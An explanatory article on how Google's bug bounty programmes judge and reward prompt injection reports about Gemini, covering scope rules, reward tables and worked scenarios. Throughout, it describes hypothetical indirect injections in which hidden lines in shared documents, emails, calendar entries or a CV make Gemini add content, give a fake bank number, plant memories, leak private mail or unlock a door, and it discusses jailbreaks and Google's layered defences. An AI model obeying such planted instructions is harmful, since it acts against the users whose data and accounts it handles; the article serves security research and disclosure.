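# How Google's bug bounty judges prompt injection reports about Gemini

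## Bug bounties and prompt injection in Gemini

Google pays outside researchers who find security flaws in its products and report them privately. Such a scheme is called a bug bounty, and Google calls its own a Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP). Since October 2023, the company has published criteria for reports about its generative AI products. The best known of these products is Gemini, an AI assistant that has its own app and also reads and summarises material in Google Workspace, the office suite that includes Gmail, Docs and Calendar.

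Some of these reports concern prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in text that Gemini reads and Gemini carries it out. Google pays for some prompt injection reports and declines others. Most of the disagreement is about how much an injection matters when it causes no harm.

### What a bounty buys

The main programme has run since November 2010. Under its rules, Google promises to respond promptly and fix bugs in a sensible time, and in exchange asks researchers for reasonable advance notice before they publish. Google is therefore paying for confidentiality and time as well as information. A researcher who publishes before Google has had a chance to fix the flaw will usually lose the reward, though Google judges each case individually. Selling the finding through a broker typically forfeits the reward too. Only the first person to report an unknown flaw qualifies,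 and researchers may attack only their own accounts.

Google does not commit to paying for reports. It calls the program "experimental and discretionary" and reserves the right to cancel it at any time, so a researcher who follows every rule can still go unpaid.

### The path of a report

Researchers submit reports through a form on Google's Bug Hunters site, explaining how to reproduce the flaw and what damage it could do. Triage, a first review that sorts reports by urgency, takes up to a few days, according to Google's *Frequently asked questions* for bug hunters. A security engineer then tries to reproduce the problem and decides whether it is a security bug, which can take another two weeks. The same document gives a figure of around 200 reports a week, which predates the surge of automated submissions in 2026.

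If the engineer finds the report convincing, they contact the team that runs the product and file an internal bug. The report's status then changes to "Accepted". A reward panel still has to vote, usually within two or three weeks, and it may decide that the report is out of scope, that the product is working as intended, or that someone else reported the problem first. The status changes to "Fixed" only after an engineer has verified the repair.

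Google closes other reports early. It marks a report "Duplicate" if the same researcher or another outside researcher has already reported the issue. It uses "Won't fix" when the behaviour is intended, when its own staff had already found the problem, or when the security impact is so small that Google accepts the risk. A researcher who thinks the engineer was wrong can add an explanation to the closed report, and Google promises to reply.

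The panel consists of senior product security staff who meet weekly. *Our Rewards Philosophy*, published by Google, describes how they judge a report. They start with the most dangerous attack they can think of that uses the flaw. They lower the severity if the attack needs other, undiscovered bugs or very unlikely behaviour by the victim, then weigh the type of exploit and the sensitivity of the product. They consider only security impact, not bad publicity or legal risk. Google pays only after a quorum has voted and agreed. This procedure is for the main programme, but Google applies the same basics to all its VRPs.

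This partly conflicts with the main programme's rules, under which Google judges the impact a report demonstrates, not the impact a flaw might have. In practice, researchers seem to need a valid attack scenario, after which the panel may identify a worse one and pay more. A researcher who reports only odd behaviour and leaves the panel to work out the harm may not get a reward.

### An injection and its consequence

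Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection. In a direct injection, the user types the malicious command. In an indirect one, the command is inside something the model reads for the user, such as an email, a document or a calendar invitation. Direct injection normally affects only the user's own session. Most of the argument about rewards concerns indirect injection because it involves a victim.

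Suppose a colleague shares meeting notes that contain an instruction near the bottom, in type too pale to notice, for any AI system summarising the notes to finish with a pancake recipe. The reader asks Gemini for a summary and gets one followed by a pancake recipe. Gemini has followed a line of the document as an instruction when it should have treated it as material to summarise.

That is a complete, successful indirect prompt injection, and its consequence is a pancake recipe.

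A hidden line in the same place could instead tell Gemini to delete Saturday's appointments, or to copy something private from the reader's email into a web link. The weakness is the same, but whether it leads to harm depends on things the pancake test didn't check. Gemini may not have access to the calendar in that setting, or it may ask the reader before deleting anything. Another part of the software may remove the link before it appears.

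A researcher who shows that Gemini followed instructions in a document has proved that an outsider can steer it, but not yet that the outsider can take or change anything. Many security researchers consider the steering itself a vulnerability, because a program that follows outsiders' instructions is unsafe whatever the first instruction is. Google instead judges the report by what the victim lost. Both positions are reasonable, but they disagree on whether the pancake recipe demonstrates a vulnerability.

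### Why Google cannot simply patch it

A programmer can correct an ordinary coding error where it occurs in the code. The standard comparison for prompt injection is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a search box, for example, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so that the database never treats the input as an instruction. According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), this fix does not carry over to language models because a model receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in line between data and instructions. The agency concluded that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. The Record quoted David C., who wrote the NCSC piece,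 calling prompt injection a "residual risk" to manage through careful design, build and operation. Google's engineers take a similar view. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) wrote that this is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

Google instead surrounds the model with defences. It lists classifiers that look for and filter out malicious instructions in emails and files, and added text that reminds the model to stick to the user's task. Gemini's software removes suspicious links from answers and does not load images from outside addresses, since fetching an image can send data to whoever runs the address. Gemini also asks the user to confirm some risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event. When a defence catches something, the user may see a notice. The classifiers and reminders are meant to stop the injection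 itself, while the link and confirmation controls can still limit the damage after an injection has worked. A bounty that pays for consequences tests those later controls in particular.

This also makes it hard to apply the panel's usual practice of paying once per root cause, however many places a flaw appears in. Google has evidently kept paying after the first report, even though in one sense every prompt injection has the same root cause, the lack of separation between data and instructions. Gavish describes staff reproducing each new attack, checking it for duplicates and sorting it by technique and impact, which suggests that Google treats each attack route as a separate discovery.

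### Which programme takes which report

Google runs several reward programmes, and a report about Gemini could plausibly belong to more than one. The newest is the AI VRP. *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that Google requires interaction with a language model or other generative system to be an integral part of the flaw. Gmail therefore falls under two programmes. An email that takes control of Gemini belongs to the AI VRP, while a conventional web flaw in Gmail that would work with no AI present presumably still belongs to the Google VRP.

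| Programme | What it takes |
|---|---|
| AI VRP | Flaws that depend on a generative model, in products such as Search, the Gemini apps, Gmail, Drive and Calendar |
| Google VRP | Flaws in Google and Alphabet web services that handle reasonably sensitive user data |
| Abuse VRP | Harmful uses of product features in those same services; its AI issues moved to the AI VRP in October 2025 |
| Cloud VRP | Flaws in Google Cloud products, but not in Workspace |
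| Chrome VRP | Flaws in the Chrome browser, with reward categories for its AI features |
| Open-source VRP | Flaws in software that Google publishes in its public repositories; partly suspended since October 2026 |

Google advises anyone who is unsure where to send a finding to send it to the Google VRP. Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* exclude Workspace products. The Chrome categories for AI features are recent, and Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* lists them among the changes.

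On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme because of a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid. It still accepts reports about the supply chain, meaning how the software is built and distributed. Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, reported that Google expects to give an update in the first quarter of 2027. Google had already tightened the programme's rules in March. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, wrote that some reports by then contained invented explanations of how to trigger a bug, and others pointed to real mistakes in code that no attacker could reach. The suspension does not cover the AI VRP, which already takes reports of open-source flaws closely tied to an AI product. Google has encouraged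 researchers affected by the suspension to look for bugs under its other programmes, so some of the automated submissions may move there.

### From the 2023 criteria to the AI programme

Google (2023) published its criteria for AI reports on 26 October 2023, as a table of attack scenarios marked in or out of scope. Prompt injection was in scope, with conditions about its effect on a victim. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content its safety rules forbid, were out of scope when they affected only the user's own session.

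For the next two years these reports went through the Abuse VRP. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, which is a loophole that requires a fix, from an abuse risk, which is often inherent in a useful feature and calls for protections around it. Prompt injection has features of both. It resembles an abuse risk because Gemini has to read other people's documents to summarise them, and Google cannot remove that ability without removing the feature. But an injection that sends a user's email to a stranger also looks like a security breach by any ordinary standard.

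Google launched its dedicated AI VRP on 6 October 2025. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), two Google vice presidents, announced in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that AI issues would move out of the Abuse VRP and that a single set of reward tables would cover both abuse and security. They also asked people to report objectionable content through the feedback button inside each product, because the button records the model version and the user's context, which the safety teams need to diagnose problems and retrain models.

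### Scope, severity and fixing

Google's bug bounty excludes prompt injections that only make Gemini produce odd or offensive text, which it treats as content issues, but it does pay for harms such as changes to someone's account, even when prompt injection is the route. This distinction reconciles two press reports on the programme's launch. Infosecurity Magazine reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues would be out of scope, while heise reported that the qualifying bugs included prompt injections that a victim cannot see and that change the victim's account. A researcher who believed that all prompt injections were out of scope might fail to report a finding that qualifies.

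Whether a flaw is in scope does not establish how severe it is or whether Google will fix it. Scope depends on whether the programme covers that type of problem in that product. The panel judges severity by the damage the flaw could do. Severity is also separate from the priority label a report gets at triage, which Google uses only to sort the queue. According to Google, a report with the top priority, P1, may earn nothing, while a P4 may earn a substantial sum.

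Google's decision to pay for a report is separate from its decision to fix the problem. The panel can vote before the product team has repaired anything, so a paid report may describe a flaw that still exists. Google may also change a product because of an out-of-scope report, in which case the researcher gets a credit on its Honorable Mentions board but no money. Willison (2025) noted that Google's page for Antigravity, its AI coding tool, listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection as known issues. Researchers could not earn a reward for reporting them, even though the harms are serious and Google was working on a fix.

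A fix for prompt injection may block only the reported attack. Gavish describes quick "point fixes", which are configuration changes that block a particular attack while slower retraining continues. Google can verify that the reported attack no longer works and close the case, but the model still doesn't reliably separate the text it reads from the instructions it follows, so a different attack may succeed.

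## Deciding whether a report is in scope

Before anyone at Google weighs how serious a report is, the report has to fall within the AI VRP's scope. Google publishes that scope as a definition of an AI issue, a list of eight harms and some exclusions. It doesn't set these out as a procedure, but a researcher can turn them into four questions:

1. Is a generative model an integral part of the flaw?
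2. Does the flaw harm someone other than the person reporting it?
3. Which of Google's categories does the harm fit?
4. Did Google already know about the issue?

A report that fails on any of these will normally earn nothing, even if the injection works every time. Google drew up the current categories partly because the older criteria were confusing. Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett, the security engineering managers who wrote the launch post, admitted that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

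### Is the model part of the flaw?

According to Infosecurity Magazine, an exchange in natural language counts as interaction with a model. An email whose hidden instructions Gemini follows passes this test easily, because the instructions have no effect without Gemini.

A researcher might also use Gemini to find a real flaw in open-source software. The flaw is then in that software, not in Gemini. Google ruled out such reports in its 2023 criteria, on the grounds that anyone could already do the same with publicly available code-analysis tools.

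The researcher must also have verified the finding and describe a clear threat in plain language. Google has good reason to require this, because a language model can easily write a believable account of an attack on Gemini that nobody has tried. When Google stopped accepting product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme, it described the vast majority of the automated submissions as invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

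### Who suffers the harm?

Most of the AI VRP's categories require an attack to reach another user's account, data or product. Getting Gemini to insult you doesn't meet this requirement, because it affects only your own conversation.

Researchers may attack only their own accounts, which makes it a little awkward to show that a stranger could plant instructions for Gemini. They usually get around this by using two accounts of their own. They send an email or share a file from the attacker's account, then ask Gemini for a summary from the victim's. Testing within a single account may show that Gemini follows planted instructions, but not whether a stranger could have planted them.

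The victim can also be Google. Two of the categories, model theft and unauthorised use, cover losses to the company and don't require harm to another user. Google already counted harm to itself in 2023, when it excluded some model errors only if they offered no feasible path to "Google or user harm".

### Which category does the harm fit?

Google labels its eight categories S1, S2 and A1 to A6. The letters presumably stand for security and abuse, since the programme merged the rewards for both. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* summarised the conditions, almost all of which describe what the attack achieves without specifying the method.

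Rogue actions, the first category, are attacks that change a victim's account or data with a clear security impact. Google's example is an indirect prompt injection that makes Google Home, its system for controlling household devices, unlock a door. In an example from heise, a manipulated calendar entry opens smart shutters and switches lights on or off. Lights seem a weak case of "clear security impact", but heise also says the category includes changes that are merely undesirable for the victim. An unauthorised effect on the victim's home therefore seems enough to put a report in the category, with the panel left to judge how much it matters.

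Sensitive data exfiltration means leaking a victim's private information without their approval, as when an injection summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker's account. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* reports this example and the unlocked door. Approval matters because Gemini asks users to confirm some risky actions. If Gemini showed the victim the full message and the recipient, and the victim agreed to send it, Google could reasonably say that they had approved. It is less clear how Google should judge a report if the injection disguised what the victim was agreeing to.

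Access control bypass also involves taking data, in this case by getting past the part of the software that decides who can open what. SecurityWeek lists it separately from leaks of sensitive information, so the category seems to cover data that the attacker should not have been able to reach but that is not especially private. A researcher who gets Gemini to return a harmless file from a restricted folder has still bypassed a control, and the file's contents mainly affect which category applies.

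In context manipulation, the attacker persistently alters the victim's AI environment, for instance by planting something in the memory that Gemini carries from one conversation to the next. A shared document that adds a pancake recipe to one summary has no lasting effect. If the same document made Gemini store an instruction to add a recipe to every future summary, the attacker would have made a lasting change to the assistant's behavior, and the report could plausibly qualify even though the recipes are harmless.

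Cross-user denial of service, where an attacker stops a product from working for someone else, also has to be persistent. An email that makes Gemini fail once would not meet this condition if Gemini works when the victim tries again, but an email that leaves it unusable in the victim's account might.

Phishing enablement has the most conditions. Phishing is tricking people into giving up passwords or other secrets, often with a page that imitates a trusted company. To qualify, an attacker must inject HTML, the code that makes up web pages, into a Google-branded site. The injected content must persist, reach other users, and appear without a warning that it is user-generated. The panel must also find the attack convincing. Android Authority's *Google's ready to pay up to $20,000 if you can break Gemini* (2025) gave a phishing link in an AI search answer as an example of what Google wants reported.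 That example may not qualify, since a link in a single answer is neither persistent nor visible to other users.

Model theft covers attacks that extract a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Unauthorised use covers attacks that switch on Google's server-side features without authorisation, which could include a feature reserved for paying customers. Neither is closely related to planting instructions in somebody's email, although an injection could in principle be a step towards either.

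### Did Google already know?

Google excluded "issues that we already know about" in its 2023 AI criteria, as it does in its other programmes.

For most products, "known" seems to mean that Google already knows about the specific attack being reported, since it treats each new injection route as a separate discovery. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* named prompt injection first among the risks the AI VRP was set up to address, so the general weakness can hardly count as a known issue.

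Google can also apply the exclusion much more broadly, as it did with its coding tool Antigravity. A report about Antigravity could be excluded even if it involved a model, a victim and stolen data.

This is the only one of the four questions that researchers cannot fully answer before submitting. They can check a product's public list of known issues, but they cannot see which attacks Google's staff have found or which reports from other people are in the queue.

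### What the 2025 rules changed

When Google extended its bounty to generative AI, Richardson and Hansen (2023) argued in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* that outside researchers, not the companies that make the products, find some of the biggest vulnerabilities. Two months later, Crisp and Keller (2023) of Google presented the expanded programme in *Establishing Reward Criteria for Reporting Bugs in AI Products* as a way to get outsiders to find and report problems specific to AI.

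The 2023 criteria reflected that interest in what was new about AI. Google grouped them mostly by technique: prompt attacks, training data extraction, manipulation of models, adversarial perturbation (inputs crafted to make a model err) and model theft. Under each technique, it specified which outcomes were in scope. In 2025, Google grouped the criteria by outcome instead. The table matches each type of report Google accepted in 2023 with its nearest 2025 equivalent.

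| In scope in 2023 | Nearest 2025 category | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|
| Injections invisible to the victim that change the victim's account or assets | Rogue actions | Kept, with a requirement of clear security impact |
| Injections into tools whose responses drive decisions that directly affect victims | None | Narrowed: the attack must also cause a listed harm |
| Extraction of the model's initial instructions, if they contain sensitive information | Sensitive data exfiltration, if the information belongs to a victim | Probably narrowed |
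| Recovery of sensitive, non-public training data | Sensitive data exfiltration | Folded into a broader category |
| Hidden triggers or tampered training data that change a victim's account or data | Rogue actions | Kept through the effect on the victim |
| Misclassification in a security control that an attacker can exploit | None | Depends on the harm that follows |
| Theft of a confidential model's exact architecture or weights | Model theft | Kept for the model's parameters |
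| No separate line | Phishing enablement, context manipulation, access control bypass, unauthorised use, cross-user denial of service | Added as named categories |

The additions are smaller than they look, because in 2023 Google already had a catch-all line for any other flaw in an AI tool that clearly met its standards for a security or abuse issue. A researcher who corrupted a victim's stored memory could have argued for a reward under that line, but researchers no longer have to make that argument because Google now names the harm.

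The loss of the line about decisions may matter more. Suppose a hidden sentence in a job application leads an AI tool to recommend against the other applicants. Under the 2023 wording, a researcher could argue that the tool's response was used to make a decision that directly affected those applicants. The same attack has no obvious place among the 2025 categories, because it changes nobody's account and leaks no data. It might still be in scope, since Infosecurity Magazine describes the list of qualifying vulnerabilities as not exhaustive, but that would be at the panel's discretion.

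Google's definition of rogue actions, as quoted by TechRadar, no longer requires the injection to be invisible to the victim. heise still used the older wording when it described the new programme, so the requirement may remain in Google's guidance. A visible attack can also do damage, particularly if the victim notices the strange text only after the attack has, for example, opened a door. Under the Abuse VRP, Google also considered whether a victim would be likely to notice an attack when it estimated the attack's probability. It seems better to consider this there than in a rule about scope.

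Google changed its exclusions less. Jailbreaks, hallucinations (false model output stated as fact) and copyright complaints were out of scope in 2023, and Google still treats them as content issues to be reported through the feedback button.

The AI categories seem to have stayed unchanged through 2026, while Google revised the rules for several other programmes, including Android and Chrome. SecurityWeek reported that payouts for individual bugs might fall as AI tools changed how people find flaws.

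### The claim that Google excludes prompt injection

Both of Google's published examples, the unlocked door and the emailed summary, are prompt injections. SecurityWeek made the same mistake as Infosecurity Magazine when it reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues (cases where a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend) were out of scope.

The error is understandable because people often use "prompt injection" loosely for any prompt that makes a model misbehave, including jailbreaks. Google was explaining why it did not want reports about bad content, and the two terms are easily confused in that context. But SecurityWeek's article later lists attacks that modify a victim's account or leak their data as in scope, and an indirect injection is an obvious way to carry out either.

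Android Authority described the rule more accurately, as a test of consequences. It contrasted attacks on a user's Google account with a line in a CV that makes a recruiter's AI tool add a flan recipe to its reply. Both could use the same technique, but only the account attacks cause a harm on Google's list.

It is safest for a researcher to open the report with what an attacker can do to a user, and explain the injection technique afterwards. An engineer who first reads "Anyone who can share a document with a user can read that user's email" can identify the victim and the category. If the report instead opens with "Gemini follows instructions in a shared document", the engineer is more likely to file it as a content issue.

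### Why jailbreaks are out of scope

Google has given three main reasons for excluding jailbreaks. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a study of how AI companies handle vulnerability reports, includes two of them: a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". In 2025 Google added a third, that a bounty was the wrong format for content problems, and said it would rather receive them through the feedback tools in its products.

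The point about the user's own session is convincing for most jailbreaks. Someone who works hard to make Gemini write an offensive poem receives the output they wanted. Piao and colleagues similarly argue that nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct the spelling in an abusive letter.

The argument is weaker when the answer could help the user hurt other people, who may never have opened Gemini. In 2023, Google dealt with part of this problem by separately excluding harmful uses that were already possible with other tools, such as getting an answer that is already available online. Read literally, the 2023 rule about content in the user's own session also excluded jailbreaks that produce something dangerous the user could not have found elsewhere. Such a jailbreak could be far more serious than an injection that switches on somebody's lights.

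Google probably treats prompt injections differently from jailbreaks because its link and confirmation controls can often contain an injection after the model has gone wrong, and a report can show that one of those controls failed. With a jailbreak, the text is usually the whole harm. Google can filter the output, but there is no later step, such as an email leaving the account, for it to block. The difficulty of preventing jailbreaks completely can't explain the difference alone, because nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection completely either, and Google pays for those reports.

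Infeasibility also doesn't rule out paying for some jailbreaks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run a bounty focused on universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that get past a model's safeguards across many different requests. A company that pays only for those doesn't have to pay for an endless supply of one-off tricks.

Google's case for the feedback button is mostly practical and fairly good. The button records the model version, which matters because a jailbreak may work on one version and fail on the next. The safety team can also learn little from one odd answer, while thousands of reports might show a pattern worth retraining the model to avoid. But Google pays nothing for reports sent this way, so a researcher who has spent weeks on a jailbreak that works on almost any topic has little reason to use the button.

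None of these reasons properly covers bad content that an attacker puts into someone else's session. Suppose a hidden line in an email makes Gemini's summary tell the reader to call a fake number for their bank. The reader did not ask for this, and calling the number could cost them money. But the attack changes nothing in their account, sends no data out, and ends with that summary, so it is hard to place in any of the eight categories. In 2023 Google limited its exclusion of misleading content to "your own session", which left more room to argue for such a report than the current categories do.

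### How other AI companies draw the line

Google's position is fairly typical of the few companies that have published one. Piao and colleagues looked for vulnerability reporting rules at 264 AI companies, which they took from product lists by the market research firm Gartner. They found no reporting channel at 96 of them. The other 168 had some kind of policy, but only 48, or 18% of the whole sample, explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

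The team divided what those 48 companies had written into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. To check that the sorting was reliable, two of the researchers independently sorted the same 100 passages. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (1 is perfect agreement). The team then counted how often policies placed each type of AI vulnerability in or out of scope.

| Type of issue | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
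|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of a security goal, such as unauthorised access to data | 29 | 3 | 91% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages are based on a small number of companies. If one company moved prompt injection out of scope, the share that accepts it would fall from 71% to 64%. If one moved jailbreaking into scope, that share would rise from 27% to 36%. The percentages also leave out companies whose policies don't mention the issue, and some of those may well accept such reports. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, even though its policy doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities.

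Counting policies as "in scope" also leaves out their conditions. In the policies the team collected, which run to August 2025, Google accepted prompt injection only when it affected a victim in certain ways. A company that paid for every successful injection would look the same in the table. Probably few of these companies would pay for the pancake recipe, despite the 71% figure.

The companies' reasons for excluding AI issues overlap with Google's. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, the reason closest to Google's argument about the user's own session. Seven said the behaviour was to be expected from a model, five said the problem could not be reproduced reliably, and four accepted the risk as low. Only two argued, as Google does, that a fix is infeasible. One of them, OpenAI, described such problems as "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

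The high figure for breached security goals helps to explain the categories Google introduced in 2025, two months after the study's data ends. Companies nearly always accept a report that an attacker reached someone's data, but they disagree much more when a policy names the technique. Piao and colleagues suggest that this supports treating AI flaws like any others, so if a bug leaks private data, it should not matter whether the attacker used a database command or a sentence in an email. Google's categories follow that logic closely.

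The same logic excludes many publicly reported AI failures. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found that 41% involved discrimination, toxic content or misinformation. Only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such problems. Google appeared in the discrimination cases more often than any other company. The database relies heavily on press coverage, and visible failures are more likely to make the news than a quiet theft of data, so the true share of these problems may be lower than 41%.

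Piao and colleagues recommended that companies track bad content through dedicated reporting channels and share enough data for outside researchers to study the harm. They did not conclude that bounties should pay for reports of such content. Google's feedback button provides a dedicated channel, but it sends reports to Google's own safety teams, which does not by itself give outside researchers the data.

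## Setting the severity and the reward

Until October 2025, the Abuse VRP's panel set the reward for a prompt injection by rating how much harm the attack could do and how probable it was, then looking up the amount on a grid. Under the AI VRP, the panel starts from the category of harm and the product involved. The same report can earn very different amounts under the two systems, and the newer one does not always pay more.

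### The Abuse VRP: impact and probability

Google began paying for reports of abuse risks in 2018, before Gemini existed. One of its examples is submitting many fake reviews to change a business's rating on Google Maps. *Announcing new reward amounts for abuse risk researchers* (Henson and Hupa, 2020) raised the rewards. By then, the programme had identified more than 750 previously unknown risks. From October 2023, the panel rated attacks on AI products on the same scale as abuse risks.

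| | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High probability** | Up to $13,337 | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 |
| **Medium probability** | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 | $100 to $500 |
| **Low probability** | $1,337 | $100 to $500 | Hall of Fame credit |

The strange amounts are a hacker joke, since 1337 looks like "leet", short for elite. Hall of Fame credit is public acknowledgement without payment.

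Google defines impact as the attack's potential to cause privacy violations, financial loss and other harm to users, together with the number of users at risk. Probability depends on what the attacker needs beforehand, such as a guess at the victim's ID or prior access to the victim's device or account, and on how likely the victim is to discover the attack. A hidden instruction that produces an obviously strange summary would therefore score lower than one that quietly changes a calendar entry.

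The definition doesn't include how often an attack works. Success rate matters more for a language model than for ordinary software, because the same instruction can succeed in one conversation and fail in the next. The panel could presumably consider it anyway, but a researcher couldn't tell from the grid whether an injection that worked one time in five had a high, medium or low probability.

Google gave the two axes equal weight. A severe attack that would rarely succeed earned $1,337, as did a minor one that would succeed consistently. The top reward required a high rating on both axes, and a medium rating on either cut the maximum from $13,337 to $5,000.

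The panel could also depart from the grid. It could pay more for an unusually clever or severe attack and less for one that required the victim to do something unusual. It could treat one report as several bugs, or pay a single reward for several closely related reports.

Most rewards were probably well below the maximum. Google (2025) reported paying over $290,000 in 2024 for more than 250 valid abuse bugs, an average of roughly $1,160, which is slightly less than the middle amount in the grid. This covers all kinds of abuse reports, so the average for AI reports may have been different. For 2025, SecurityWeek reports that Google paid over $890,000 through the AI VRP and $482,000 for abuse reports that did not involve AI. The AI VRP existed for less than three months of that year, so its total probably includes AI reports that Google received before October.

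### The AI VRP: harm and product

The AI VRP has three product tiers. According to SecurityWeek, the flagship tier covers AI features in Google Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications. *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* (McDade, 2025) lists Gmail, Drive, Meet and Calendar among those core applications. The standard tier covers AI Studio, where developers build software with Gemini, the coding agent Jules, and the remaining Workspace applications. Other AI integrations in Google products are in the lowest tier, with some exceptions.

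The tier sets the maximum for each category of harm.

| Category | Highest reward | Effect of the product tier |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions (S1) | $20,000 | $15,000 in standard products, $10,000 in other products |
| Sensitive data exfiltration (S2) | $15,000 | Also $15,000 in standard products, $10,000 in other products |
| Context manipulation | $5,000 | Highest in flagship products |
| Phishing enablement | $5,000 | Highest in flagship products |
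| Model theft | $5,000 | Highest in flagship products |
| Access control bypass | Less than $5,000 | Highest in flagship products |
| Unauthorised use | Less than $5,000 | Highest in flagship products |
| Cross-user denial of service | Less than $5,000 | $100 in standard products |

Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* lists a $5,000 maximum for context manipulation, and McDade's article gives the same figure for phishing enablement and model theft. *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program* (Miliani, 2025) lists $100 for denial of service as the lowest reward.

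All these amounts date from October 2025, and Google changes its rewards. *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google quadrupled the base rates for memory safety flaws in Chrome, partly reversing earlier cuts. A researcher planning weeks of work on Gemini should check the current table first.

Google offers the same reward for leaking private data from a standard product as from a flagship one. It may consider private data equally worth protecting in both. For rogue actions, it offers $5,000 less for a standard product than for a flagship one.

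Google also pays fairly similar amounts for AI flaws and conventional ones. In February 2025, it offered between $13,337 and $31,337 for a conventional flaw in its own applications that exposed a user's confidential information, depending on how sensitive the domain was. The $15,000 for an injection with the same result is near the bottom of that range. This seems reasonable, because an attacker with a conventional flaw can often take the data directly, while an attacker using an injection usually has to wait for the victim to ask Gemini for something.

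A report can fit more than one category, such as when an injection plants a memory that later leaks the victim's email. Google has promised that one panel will review all the rewards and pay the highest amount available across its abuse and security tables. Researchers therefore don't need to worry much about choosing the right category, but they still have to demonstrate the more serious harm.

### How $20,000 becomes $30,000

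The highest base reward is $20,000. The $30,000 in most headlines includes bonus multipliers for a report's quality and novelty, which Google adopted from its main programme.

Under the main programme's rules of February 2025, the panel multiplied the base reward by 1.5 for an exceptional report, by 1 for a good one and by 0.5 for a poor one. A good report describes the flaw accurately, gives reliable steps to reproduce it and briefly demonstrates its impact. An exceptional report also analyses the root cause and proposes a patch or an effective mitigation.

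If the AI panel applies the same figures to a $20,000 flaw, the three grades of report would earn $30,000, $20,000 and $10,000. An exceptional report of a $15,000 data leak would earn $22,500, more than the $20,000 for a good report of a rogue action.

It is hard to say what a proposed patch for a prompt injection would look like, since nobody knows how to remove the root cause. But a researcher could find out why a defence failed, for example why Gemini's software left a suspicious link in an answer, and suggest a change that would have prevented the failure. That would presumably count as a proposed patch, since Google's engineers could use it.

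The value of novelty is less clear. The February 2025 rules had no novelty multiplier, and quality alone could raise a reward by half. By October, Google was describing multipliers for both quality and novelty, but the combined maximum was still 1.5 times the base reward. Google may have split the increase between the two or capped the total. Either way, researchers can't tell from the $30,000 figure how much novelty adds.

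Google sometimes adds temporary bonuses for reports about chosen targets. Under its *Bonus Awards Rules*, a 50% bonus on a $1,000 reward adds $500. Google extended these bonuses to abuse reports in September 2023, a month before it published its criteria for AI. If it offered one for the AI VRP, a report could in principle earn more than $30,000. Google may also choose to double a reward that the researcher gives to charity.

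### One hidden instruction, five endings

Suppose an attacker shares a Google Drive file containing a hidden instruction. The victim asks Gemini to summarize the file, and Gemini follows the instruction. The table compares five possible outcomes, assuming a good report, a flagship product and no request for confirmation. The Abuse VRP ratings are estimates, because the panel made the final decision.

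| What Gemini does | Likely Abuse VRP result | Likely AI VRP maximum | What the panel must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds an odd word to the summary | Out of scope, or Hall of Fame credit at best | $0, as a content issue | Almost nothing |
| Gives a false support number | Medium impact, medium probability: $1,337 | $0, or $5,000 if the panel accepts it as phishing enablement | Whether to reward a harm that doesn't clearly fit any category |
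| Stores a planted memory | Medium impact, medium probability: $1,337 | $5,000, as context manipulation | Whether the change persists, and how much the victim has to do |
| Sends private mail to the attacker | High impact, high probability: up to $13,337 | $15,000, as sensitive data exfiltration | How private the data is |
| Unlocks the victim's front door | High impact, medium probability: $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $20,000, as a rogue action | Which product tier applies |

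The odd word, like the pancake recipe, earns no money under either system.

The reward for the false support number is the hardest to estimate. Under the Abuse VRP, a researcher could point to financial loss, which Google named in its definition of impact, and argue that most people wouldn't recognise a wrong number. The attack still needs the victim to call, so medium probability seems about right. Under the AI VRP, the attack has no obvious category, so the likely reward falls from $1,337 to nothing.

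The reward for the planted memory probably rises. Context manipulation pays up to $5,000, and the researcher only has to show a lasting change, whereas the Abuse VRP's panel would have asked what harm the change did. Google rated one report about Gemini's memory low under the old system, so even $1,337 may be too high an estimate of the reward under the grid.

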